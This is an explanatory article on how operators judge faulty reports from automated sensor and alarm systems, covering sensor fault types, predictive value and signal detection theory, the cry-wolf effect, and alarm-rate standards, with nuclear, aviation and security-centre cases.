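# How people detect faults in automated sensor and alarm systems

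## What does the operator of an automated sensor system do?

An automated sensor system measures some part of the world, uses the measurements to determine whether anything needs attention, and passes the result to a person. Examples include smoke detectors, cockpit warnings, bedside heart monitors, power station alarm panels and software that watches computer networks for intruders. The person who receives the result is the operator, who may be a pilot, a nurse, a control-room engineer or a security analyst. The result is called a report, and it can be a reading, an alarm, a classification or a diagnosis. Some reports are wrong, so the operator has to decide whether to believe each one, often without being able to see directly what the system is measuring. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined that decision for decades. Engineers have also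 worked on the problem, by building systems that check themselves.

### From event to action

An automated system's report reaches the operator after several steps. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes these steps in nuclear plants. A sensor responds to a physical event. Processing units convert the sensor's signal into a usable form and may calculate further quantities from it. A logic unit compares the results with set criteria and may start or stop equipment accordingly. Control room displays can draw on any of these components, but they mostly draw on the processors and the logic, so an operator seldom sees the raw sensor readings.

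The criterion for an alarm is often a single threshold. *A First-Out Alarm Detection Method via Association Rule Mining and Correlation Analysis* describes how this works in industry. When a variable leaves its normal range, the alarm signal changes from 0 to 1, a light or sound alerts the operator, and the operator acts to bring the variable back. Newer systems may use a trained classifier instead of the threshold, but the other steps stay the same.

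One example is a tank with straight sides and a floor area of one square metre. It has a level gauge, flow meters on the inlet and outlet pipes, and an alarm that sounds when the level reading reaches 2.5 metres. Normally, five litres flow in and five flow out each second, so the level stays at 2.0 metres. Each extra litre per second of inflow would raise the level by one millimetre per second.

Now the inlet valve slips and lets in six litres a second. The level rises, and the alarm sounds after 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. This is a process fault, meaning a fault in the equipment being monitored, and the alarm is correct. On another day the valve holds, but the level gauge starts to drift upward by a millimetre a second. This is a sensor fault, and the alarm sounds after the same 500 seconds even though the level is still 2.0 metres. In a third case, the valve and gauge both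 work, but a mistake in the software's temperature correction adds the same millimetre a second to the reading. An operator who looks only at the level trace and the alarm sees a straight line climbing to 2.5 metres and a flashing light in all three cases.

The drifting gauge and the bad correction both produce a faulty report, meaning one that does not match the true state of the world, whatever the cause. The report is not faulty in the case of the slipping valve, because it correctly shows that something is wrong with the tank.

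The flow meters help here. They read six in and five out when the valve has slipped, and five and five when it has not. They cannot separate a drifting gauge from bad software; for that, somebody has to compare the gauge's raw signal with the figure on the screen. And they help only if both of them exist. The NRC, drawing on work by Reising and Sanderson, describes a tank with no inlet meter, where software calculates the inflow from the other readings:

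inflow = outflow + floor area × rate of rise in level

If a drifting gauge feeds into that sum, the display shows six litres a second coming in when the real flow is five. The slipped valve produces the same readings. Operators learn in training to trust their instruments, and the NRC thinks anyone looking at such a display would be unlikely to suspect the gauge.

Software errors can also mislead operators in a real plant. On 29 June 2006, the control software for Unit 2 of the St. Lucie nuclear plant calculated a feedwater flow slightly below the real one. The plant's estimate of reactor power depended on that flow, so the indicated power was too low, and the operator raised power past the licensed limit.

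Sensors can develop faults other than drift. In *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, Balaban, Saxena and colleagues define a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the sensor's output when nothing is wrong with the system under test. They classify these faults by the shape of the error. In the table below, X is the true value and Y is the sensor's output, and the formulas leave out the small random noise that every sensor has.

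| Sensor fault | Output | Level gauge when the true level is 2.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Y = X + b | A steady 2.3 m |
| Drift | Y = X + b(t) | 2.0 m at first, then a slow climb |
| Scaling | Y = a × X | 2.5 m, if a = 1.25 |
| Noise | Y is random | Values that jump about and mean nothing |
| Stuck | Y = C | The same figure, even after the level moves |
| Loss of signal | Y = 0 | 0 m |
| Intermittent | Any of these, on and off | Normal readings with brief lapses |

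A dead gauge that reads zero is easy to notice. Bias and drift are harder to notice because the reading can stay near its normal range and still change with the real quantity. For example, if the bond between a thermocouple (a temperature sensor made from two joined metals) and a hot surface weakens, the thermocouple will be slightly cooler than the surface and give a low but plausible reading. According to Balaban and colleagues, intermittent faults are the hardest to track because they come and go at random.

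### Four outcomes and two human errors

An alarm either sounds or stays silent, and the condition it is meant to detect is either present or absent, so there are four possible outcomes. In signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, they are called hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

| | The level really is too high | The level is normal |
|---|---|---|
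| **Alarm sounds** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Alarm stays silent** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The same grid applies to any detector. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a study of in-car warnings, counts a hazard without a cue as a miss and a cue without a hazard as a false alarm. Lowering the tank's threshold from 2.5 metres to 2.2 would catch real overfills sooner but would also turn more harmless ripples into alarms. An alarm's predictive value, the probability that it is true once it has sounded, depends on the threshold and on how rare real overfills are. An alarm can also be accurate but useless. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms from nuisance alarms, which annoy because they don't take context into account, such as when the high-level alarm sounds during a filling that the operator has planned.

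An automated aid's misses and false alarms can each lead to a corresponding human error. Skitka, in *Automation*, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it. A commission error is following the aid's warning or instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. The NRC uses the terms more broadly, with omission covering any required action that personnel fail to complete and commission covering any wrong action they take. Skitka's narrower definitions are more useful for studying faulty reports because they tie the person's error to the machine's.

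Skitka measured both errors with 80 students and a computer task modelled on flying, in which they tracked a moving target, called in waypoints and watched gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The group with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right about the other 88. Students in a laboratory have little to lose, so these rates may not carry over to a control room. But both groups had the same accurate gauges,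 so missing information is unlikely to explain the omissions.

### Noticing, deciding and acting

An operator who receives a faulty report has to notice that something is wrong, decide whether the process or the report is at fault, and then act. The operator can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next.

Operators can fail to notice a fault. In one event that the NRC reviewed, a plant's overhead alarm panel locked up, and the crew worked for more than an hour without knowing. An operator discovered the fault when an alarm appeared on an auxiliary printer but the matching window on the panel did not light up.

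Trained crews seem to go wrong most often when deciding what is happening. The NRC cites simulator experiments in which 70 percent of crew errors were errors of situation assessment, the step where operators work out the plant's condition and its cause. These errors also last longer. An operator who understands the situation but presses the wrong button will probably notice, because the plant does not respond as expected, while one who misunderstands the situation may take a series of wrong actions that are all consistent with the misunderstanding.

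An operator who trusts a faulty sensor can also be right by luck, so a run of correct judgements is poor evidence that the sensor works. The NRC gives the example of a level gauge on a pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure of a reactor's cooling water. If the gauge has failed low, an operator who trusts it will be right when the level is low and wrong when it is normal. If the gauge has frozen at a normal value, the operator will be right until the level stops being normal.

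The right action depends on whether the operator has correctly decided if the fault is in the equipment or the gauge. If a valve has slipped, the tank's operator should cut the inflow. If the gauge has drifted, shutting the inlet while the outflow continues at five litres a second will empty a properly working tank in under seven minutes. An operator who opens a valve to raise the level and sees no change on the gauge may also conclude that a pump has failed, when the level is rising and the gauge is stuck.

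### Supervisory control and Bainbridge's argument

For most of a shift the operator does none of this, because the automation is running the plant. The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this arrangement supervisory control. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) quotes his definition, in which a person from time to time gives a computer goals and receives information back, while the computer runs the continuous loop of sensing and adjusting. The supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the computer, monitors the result, intervenes when necessary and learns from what happened. At the tank, the operator sets a target of 2.0 metres and a controller works the inlet valve.

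Such control can hide a fault from the level trace. If the gauge drifts upward, the controller reduces the inflow to hold the reading at 2.0 metres, so the trace stays flat while the real level falls by a millimetre a second. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the change until it can no longer be controlled.

That warning is part of a larger argument by Bainbridge. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves people whatever was too hard to automate. The operator must then monitor the automation and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can. Bainbridge argues that automation undermines both tasks.

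Operators need manual control skills to take over from an automated system, but these skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few actions and little overshoot. After months of only monitoring, the same operator may make the process oscillate around the target, and will then struggle to tell whether the cause is a plant fault or their own corrections. Operators who only monitor also lose track of the current state of the process, or never learn it. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to step in quickly has had no such preparation, and the process is probably behaving abnormally at that point and requires more skill than usual.

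Monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. So designers add an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. A deeper problem is that if the computer is there because it decides faster and on more data than a person can, no person can check its decisions step by step as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, and adds that the most successful systems may need the most investment in operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

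Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, backed by a handful of studies, but later data support its claim about takeover. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation took on more of the work, workload fell and routine performance improved, but awareness of the situation and performance after a failure got worse. Bainbridge's claim about monitoring is probably too strong, because it holds only for an operator who would have to repeat the computer's reasoning to check it. The tank's operator can catch a drifting gauge by comparing two flow meters, without knowing how the level software works. Operators may not make such comparisons when a system has long been reliable. Checking a system less than its true reliability warrants is called complacency.

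### A current case: pumps that report their own anomalies

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a pump manufacturer whose customer service team uses sensors to monitor pumps at its customers' sites. The monitoring tool detects possible problems in two ways. Rules send a notification when a reading crosses a threshold based on earlier malfunctions. Unsupervised machine learning flags readings that stand out from the rest. It needs no labelled examples of breakdowns, so it can detect problems nobody has seen before, but its flags don't identify the cause. An outlier might come from a worn bearing, a failing sensor or a customer who has started to run the pump differently.

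People therefore judge the flags. The team includes electricians and mechatronic engineers, who know pumps, and data analysts, who know the tool. They often consult the customer before deciding what to do. The analysts do not assume that every outlier is a serious problem. In the workflow that Herrmann derives from the case, a suspicion can come from the sensors or from an operator on site, and either can lead people to query the AI system further and inspect the equipment at the plant. Depending on how sure they are, they start a repair, only prepare one, or reject the warning. Weekly meetings with the developers feed the results back into the tool.

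This is supervisory control that meets some of Bainbridge's objections, because the people making the judgements handle real cases regularly and have evidence from outside the tool. But it takes labour. At a German car plant that Herrmann also studied, an early maintenance-warning system produced so many false warnings, each requiring a walk to the machine, that operators began pooling them and choosing which ones deserved a visit. Herrmann's evidence is mostly interviews and company documents, which show how the work is organised better than they show how often the judgements are right.

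### Feature consistency

An operator judges a flagged pump or a rising tank level from features. A feature is any single piece of evidence that bears on a report, such as a reading, a trend, a sound, or the fact that somebody serviced the valve this morning. Feature consistency is how far the features agree with one another, with the report, and with known physical relations. If the level reading climbs while equal amounts flow in and out, the features are inconsistent, and the operator suspects the instruments or an unmetered pipe. Engineers can measure the mismatch by calculating the residual, which is the difference between a reading and the value that the other readings imply. Features can also agree when a reading is wrong. On the tank without an inlet meter, the calculated inflow agrees perfectly with the drifting gauge because the software computed it from that gauge.

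## How likely is an alarm to be true, and how do operators respond to false ones?

An operator with no other evidence can judge an alarm only by its predictive value, the probability that the alarm is true. This probability often depends more on how rare the real event is than on how good the detector is.

### Predictive value

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how the two combine. Let p be the base rate, the share of checks on which the event is really present. Let h be the hit rate, the share of real events that set off the alarm, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of normal checks that set it off. An alarm can come about in two ways. Either the event is present and the system detects it, which has probability h × p, or the event is absent and the alarm sounds anyway, which has probability f × (1 − p). The predictive value is the true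 alarms as a share of all alarms:

predictive value = (h × p) ÷ (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose the tank's level really is too high on one check in 1,000, and the alarm has a hit rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. In 100,000 checks there are 100 real events, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds on 2 percent of the 99,900 normal checks, which makes 1,998 false alarms. Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms, or 4.7 percent, are true, even though the detector is right on 98 percent of all checks.

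Even if the alarm caught every event, its predictive value would rise only to 4.8 percent. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent, roughly the base rate. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that predictive value is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. In this example, silence is excellent evidence that no event is occurring, because the alarm stays silent on 97,902 normal checks and on only one real event.

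A detector's predictive value therefore depends on where it is used, and the same equipment can be trustworthy in one plant and nearly worthless in another. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) simulated an alarm with a constant hit rate of 80 percent and a constant false-alarm rate of 40 percent. They varied its predictive value from 10 to 90 percent by changing only the share of faulty products, from about 5 percent to about 82 percent.

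In the field, the probability that an alarm is true is often low. Conflict alerts warn air traffic controllers that two aircraft may pass too close. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts in American en-route centres were nuisance alerts. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the figure was 91 percent. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period in a West African control system and judged 313 of them false.

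### Sensitivity, criterion and why thresholds are low

Signal detection theory explains what a designer can and can't do about this. The theory assumes that each check yields one number, the strength of the evidence for an event. Normal checks give lower numbers on average and real events give higher ones, but both vary, so the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the system needs less evidence to sound an alarm. Both follow from the hit and false-alarm rates, where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve:

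d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × (z(h) + z(f))

The tank's alarm has a sensitivity (d′) of 4.38 and a criterion (c) of −0.14. It is far more sensitive than the alarm that Manzey and colleagues simulated, which had a d′ of 1.09. Moving the threshold changes the criterion but not the sensitivity, so it can only reduce misses by increasing false alarms, or the reverse. The table shows the same detector at three thresholds over 100,000 checks with 100 real events.

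| Threshold | Events missed | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 9,840 | 1.0% |
| Middle (the example above) | 1 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| High | 10 | 100 | 47% |

The designer can reduce both kinds of error at once only by raising the sensitivity, for example with a better or additional gauge.

The best threshold for a detector working alone depends on the base rate and on what each error costs. The alarm should sound when the evidence is at least β times as likely in a real event as in normal running, where

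β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The best threshold is higher when the event is rarer and lower when a miss is more harmful. On these assumptions, the middle threshold suits a designer who thinks a missed overfill is about 1,800 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a reasonable view if the tank holds something flammable. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call the usual practice the fail-safe approach. Designers set thresholds very low to minimise misses, and most of the resulting alarms are false.

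### Detector and operator as two stages

The formula for β treats a false alarm as a fixed penalty and leaves out the person who has to deal with it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, include that person by analysing flight decks, automated factories and power station control rooms as systems with two detectors in a row. An automated monitor examines the process first, and its alarm prompts a human monitor to examine the evidence and make the final decision. The human has their own sensitivity and criterion, and limited time. Because the automated monitor determines how many cases reach the human and how many of them are real, the threshold that is best for the machine alone is generally not the best for the pair.

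A simplified calculation with the tank shows why. Suppose the operator has time to investigate 1,000 alarms during the 100,000 checks, picks them at random, and always judges them correctly. The low threshold produces about 9,940 alarms, so the operator investigates about one in ten and catches about 10 of the 100 real events, even though the sensor itself misses the fewest events at this threshold. With the middle threshold, the operator catches 47. The high threshold produces only 190 alarms, so the operator investigates them all and catches 90.

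Real operators don't choose at random or judge perfectly, and they can do better with a system that gives more false alarms when the alarms are less of a burden. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, by Wickens and Colcombe, reports two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick, to simulate flying, while a traffic display alerted them to aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the basic alert produced as many misses as false alarms. In the second, the researchers lowered the threshold so that false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one. The pilots' own sensitivity in spotting conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their tracking error fell by about a tenth. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why the improvement was so large. About half the aircraft in the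 simulation were in conflict, so about 70 percent of the alerts were true even with the lower threshold. They warn against extending the result to systems where real events are rare.

Wiczorek and Meyer note that in many studies a person and an alarm together had lower sensitivity than the alarm alone, because people overruled it too often. In their own experiment, 80 students sorted products by the lengths of bars on a screen, with help from an aid that was right either 90 or 70 percent of the time. The researchers adjusted the task so that the students' unaided sensitivity would fall between those of the two aids. Students trusted the better aid about as much as their own judgement, even though it outperformed them, and they used it too little. They also followed the weaker aid, which they would have done better to ignore. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased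 their use of the better aid but did not stop them from following the weaker one.

### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

Operators who have had many false alarms may respond slowly to the next one, or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of an experiment by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded at once when 39 percent or more of the warnings were true, but much more slowly when only 25 percent were.

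Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied how often people responded to alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly three-quarters of the alarms when three-quarters were true. About 10 percent responded to all the alarms or to none.

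Probability matching is a poor strategy for an operator who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true, an operator who answers every alarm responds correctly 75 percent of the time. Answering a random three-quarters of them lowers that to 62.5 percent, because the operator ignores some true alarms and still responds to some false ones.

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of predictive values, from 10 to 90 percent, with 56 students in a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a checkpoint, where a red or green light showed whether the control system had classed each one as faulty. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, while also doing sums to keep the plant supplied with chemicals. They could not inspect the containers, but they had practised with the alarm and then seen its true error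 rates. They gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one.

When 10 percent of the alarms were true, participants eventually answered about 16 percent of them. When 70 or 90 percent were true, they answered nearly all. Individuals responded very differently at the low end, even though the averages there look like probability matching. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered every one. Far more people followed an all-or-none strategy than in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues. The training and the explicit error rates may have helped them find this strategy.

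Manzey and colleagues call ignoring such alarms rational, and in their experiment it was, because a miss cost no more than a false alarm. In general, an operator who cannot check should respond whenever

predictive value > cost of a needless response ÷ (cost of a needless response + cost of a miss)

If a missed overfill and a needless response are equally bad, the tank's operator should act on an alarm only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be true. If a missed overfill is 1,800 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.06 percent, and the operator should act on every alarm even though 95 percent of them are false. Manzey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for high-risk workplaces. They recommend a binding rule to respond every time when operators can't check an alarm and a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. Airlines already have such a rule for collision-avoidance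 alerts. Where most alarms are true and nobody can check them, Manzey and colleagues suggest automating the response, since people will follow nearly every alarm anyway.

### False terrain warnings

A rule to respond to every alarm works only if needless responses cause little disruption, and this can change. Airliners carry a terrain warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and calls out "pull up" if it predicts a collision. The position comes largely from satellite navigation. Near conflict zones, ground transmitters now broadcast counterfeit satellite signals (spoofing), which make the receiver calculate a wrong position. The warning system may then predict a collision with a mountain when the air ahead is clear.

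*Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, a July 2026 bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reports false "pull up" warnings during cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some crews responded with steep climbs that they had not coordinated with air traffic control. A steep climb is worth making to avoid a mountain, but in busy airspace it can take the aircraft towards other traffic. The terrain warning also takes priority over traffic alerts, so a crew responding to a false terrain warning may not receive an alert about that traffic.

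Spoofing raises the false-alarm rate along part of the route without changing the base rate of real terrain conflicts. By Bayes' rule, a warning that warrants immediate action over most of the world is therefore much weaker evidence over the Black Sea or the eastern Mediterranean. Crews get little help from their equipment in noticing the change. According to EASA, no cockpit alert identifies the kind of interference, and spoofing is harder to detect than jamming, which blocks the signal.

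EASA's recommendations, which are not mandatory, mostly give crews other evidence for judging a warning. EASA recommends that airlines train pilots to recognise interference and consider showing affected areas on the crew's electronic charts. It also recommends that pilots monitor their position with ground-based radio aids where possible, and compare satellite time with other clocks. This additional evidence changes the odds that a warning is true. EASA also asks manufacturers for guidance on dealing with suspected spoofing. Crews will need it because pilots who have learned to hesitate after false warnings may also hesitate when a warning is real.

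### Compliance and reliance

Operators must decide how far to trust an alarm system when it is silent as well as when it sounds. The researcher Joachim Meyer used "compliance" for acting when the alarm sounds and "reliance" for staying at ease when it does not. He proposed that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. A perfectly logical operator would behave this way. If a system gives many false alarms but never misses an event, the operator has no reason to watch the gauges until it sounds.

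Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. Earlier experiments by Dixon and Wickens, in which pilots flew a simulated drone, had suggested that misses reduced only reliance while false alarms reduced both, but the measurements were too weak to confirm this. In the new experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened on half the trials. One group worked alone, and another had an aid that made no errors. A third had an aid that never missed a failure but gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials. The fourth had an aid that never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of 40 failures. All three aided groups knew whether to expect errors, and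 of which kind.

Misses had the effect Meyer had predicted. Students whose aid missed failures tracked the target less well, presumably because they kept glancing at the gauge. When the aid sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, as fast as the group with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). False alarms hurt performance more. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to true ones, which suggests that they were double-checking each alarm. They agreed with 93 percent of the true alarms and 35 percent of the false ones. Their tracking also suffered before any alarm had sounded, when they had no reason to look at the gauge. Their average tracking error then was 243, compared with 182 for the group whose aid missed failures and between 98 and 131 for the other two groups.

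Dixon and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance are not fully independent, and that false alarms hurt overall performance more than misses do. They suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that operators come to regard the whole system as error-prone. The false alarms may instead have simply been distracting, because this aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials. The experiment had about eight students in each group, too few to tell which explanation is right.

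Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In a second experiment, participants could check each container but hardly ever did so after a green light if 98 percent of green lights were correct, even though 90 percent of the red lights were false. The two results do not necessarily conflict. The students in the chemical plant had seen a table of the alarm's error rates and could work out that green was safe, and each check took them about eight seconds. Glancing at a gauge on the same screen takes almost no time, so even slight distrust could lead people to look. Meyer's distinction seems to be a good first approximation, though false alarms sometimes undermine trust in silence as well.

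### When operators can check the raw data

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues was mainly about alarms, and it changed how we understand the cry-wolf effect. It repeated the first with 80 new students and added a button that opened a heat image of the container. The image was always accurate, but participants could not do their sums while using it.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, checking was the most common response, and nobody ignored more than 90 percent of the alarms. As a result, participants were right about 98 percent of alarms when only 10 percent were true, but about only 87 percent when 90 percent were true, because they then often followed the alarm without checking. They seemed to mind a 10 percent risk of missing a faulty container much more than a 10 percent risk of reworking a good one, although both errors lost them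 two points. But the checking also meant that they completed fewer chemical orders, averaging about 61 in the groups where no more than half the alarms were true, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

Two further experiments, with 60 students each, made checking less attractive. Doubling the steps, so that a check took about 14 seconds, made little difference, and only three people ignored more than 80 percent of their alarms. Adding a third task had a larger effect. Participants ignored most alarms when only one in ten was true, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored over 90 percent. Participants whose alarms were true three times in ten still mostly checked. The experiments suggest that operators can tolerate many false alarms if they have good raw data and enough time to use it. However, the students worked for only half an hour and had an image that was never wrong, conditions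 that favour checking. The experiments don't show how long operators would keep checking over months of shifts.

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 495 conflict alerts issued to working air traffic controllers. Of these alerts, 45 percent were false, with the share ranging from 28 to 58 percent across centres. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false ones, but the records gave no sign that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers could see the traffic on radar and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so the alert mostly confirmed or contradicted a judgement they had already made. When a conflict was hard to visualise from the radar tracks, controllers relied on the system more but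 complied with it less.

### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intruders, using software that generates alerts from logs and network traffic. Its analysts have plenty of raw data but far too little time to examine it. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) review 87 core studies of ways to sort these alerts. They cite measurements from one large centre where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack, a predictive value several hundred times lower than that of the tank's alarm.

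Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming for those with a high severity rating, and relying on the ratings their tools assign. Ndichu and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. These shortcuts resemble what the students did when Manzey and colleagues gave them a third task, except that an analyst's shortcuts can become permanent rules in the software. The evidence that a stream of false alerts worsens judgement is weaker, and comes largely from analysts' accounts of their own work.

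Many centres now want machine learning to filter alerts before a person sees them. Bayes' rule applies to the filter too, with each incoming alert as a check and a base rate of one real alert in 10,000. Suppose the filter has the same rates as the tank's alarm, so that it passes 99 percent of real alerts and 2 percent of false ones. It would remove about 98 percent of the queue, which would save a lot of work. But only about one in 200 of the remaining alerts would be real, and the filter would have discarded one in every hundred attack-related alerts without anyone looking at it. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small part of the research tested such tools in working centres. Most of it used public benchmark data or simulations, where the mix of real and false alerts may be quite different.

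### Alarm-rate limits in industry

The process industries address the shortage of time by limiting how many alarms an operator should receive. The three dominant documents in the field are Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA; first published in 1999, fourth edition November 2024), the American standard ISA-18.2, and the international standard IEC 62682. Under ISA-18.2, an average of about one new alarm every ten minutes per operator (144 a day) is very likely to be acceptable, and about two every ten minutes (288 a day) is the most an operator can manage. Engineers call more than ten alarms in ten minutes an alarm flood, which IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* defines as a rate greater than the operator can effectively manage.

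According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, which collects figures from the three documents, about 5 percent of alarms should have high priority, and the ten most frequent alarms should make up no more than about 5 percent of the total. Plants often miss these targets by a wide margin. In a university dissertation on one company's alarm records, Guy found that alarms were given high priority five to six times as often as the standards allow.

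The rates are based on workload, because an operator needs time to notice each alarm, find the cause, act, and see whether the action worked. ABB, a maker of control systems, summarises EEMUA's reasoning as follows: a person can absorb only a limited number of alarms. Beyond that limit, operators are likely to overlook important alarms, and in extreme cases they may more or less ignore the whole system. HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that operators routinely ignored alarms at an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998. Alarms there arrived at a rate of 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. Even the ordinary daily rate was above what ISA-18.2 now treats as manageable. However, the limits are round numbers drawn mainly from industrial experience, and no experiment has shown that performance breaks down at exactly two alarms in ten minutes.

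They also count true and false alarms alike. If the tank's software runs one check a minute, it produces about 30 alarms a day, which is well within the limit, but 95 percent of them are false. Five such tanks would give the operator more than 144 alarms a day. An engineer could lower the rate by raising the thresholds, but the system would then miss more real events.

### Alarms graded by likelihood

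A likelihood alarm avoids some of this trade-off by having more than two levels. The detector sounds a strong (red) alarm when the evidence passes a high threshold and a weaker (amber) one when it passes only a lower threshold. If the tank's alarm used both the middle and high thresholds from the table, 100,000 checks would produce about 190 red alarms, nearly half of them true, and about 1,900 amber alarms, only nine of them true. Operators with limited time could check the red alarms first and the amber ones when they had time.

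Laboratory results are mixed. Manzey and colleagues cite work by two of their group showing that likelihood alarms considerably improve decisions when operators have no other information. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared an ordinary alarm with three-level and four-level versions. Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels and the most with the ordinary alarm.

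Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from adding a middle alert level. Their pilots used a two-level alert in one session and a three-level alert in the other. The middle level was for aircraft that would pass at a distance close to the limit. In the first experiment, tracking was slightly worse with the three-level alert, and detection was no better. In the second, detection was worse when tracking was difficult.

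One possible reason is that the extra level gave the pilots another signal to interpret without making the strongest alert more trustworthy. In the second experiment, 30 of the 42 top-level alerts were true (71 percent), compared with 42 of the 58 ordinary alerts (72 percent). Middle-level alerts were true exactly half the time. On the tank, by contrast, an extra level would raise the predictive value of the strongest alarm from 4.7 percent to 47 percent.

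## How does consistency between features expose a faulty report?

An operator who can't see the water in a tank can still check a report that it is rising against other signs. If the report is right, more water must be flowing in than out, the pressure at the bottom must increase, and a second gauge should show the same rise. If the readings contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, or an assumption connecting them is. For instance, a tank with a hidden leak does not follow the usual relation between flow and level.

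### Five kinds of agreement

Features can agree or conflict in at least five ways, and each check has its own blind spot.

| Agreement | Example on the tank | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Between duplicate sensors | Two level gauges show the same level | Both gauges drift together |
| Between quantities linked by a physical law | The level rises as fast as the flows imply | Both flow meters read too high by the same amount |
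| Between a label and the features it implies | Software reports a leak, and the floor is wet | Somebody has just hosed the floor |
| Over time | The level never jumps by a metre in a second | A slow drift |
| With the wider situation | The level is high during a planned filling | A real overfill during that filling |

Engineers call the use of duplicate sensors hardware redundancy. Analytical redundancy replaces the duplicate with a value calculated from other measurements. *On the Selection of Calculable Residual Generators for UAV Fault Diagnosis* (2017), a paper on drones, presents the two as alternative ways of getting the information needed to find a fault. Calculating the value saves the cost and weight of another sensor, but the result is only as reliable as the relation used to calculate it.

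*Multivariable Geometric Laplace Transform and Fault Detection in Distributed-Converter Lines* (2026) describes software that detects faults on a simulated power line and estimates how far along the line they are. A fault on the line leaves a pattern in the signals that depends on its distance. When the simulated problem was in a sensor, the signals didn't fit any position on the line, so the software labelled it a sensor fault.

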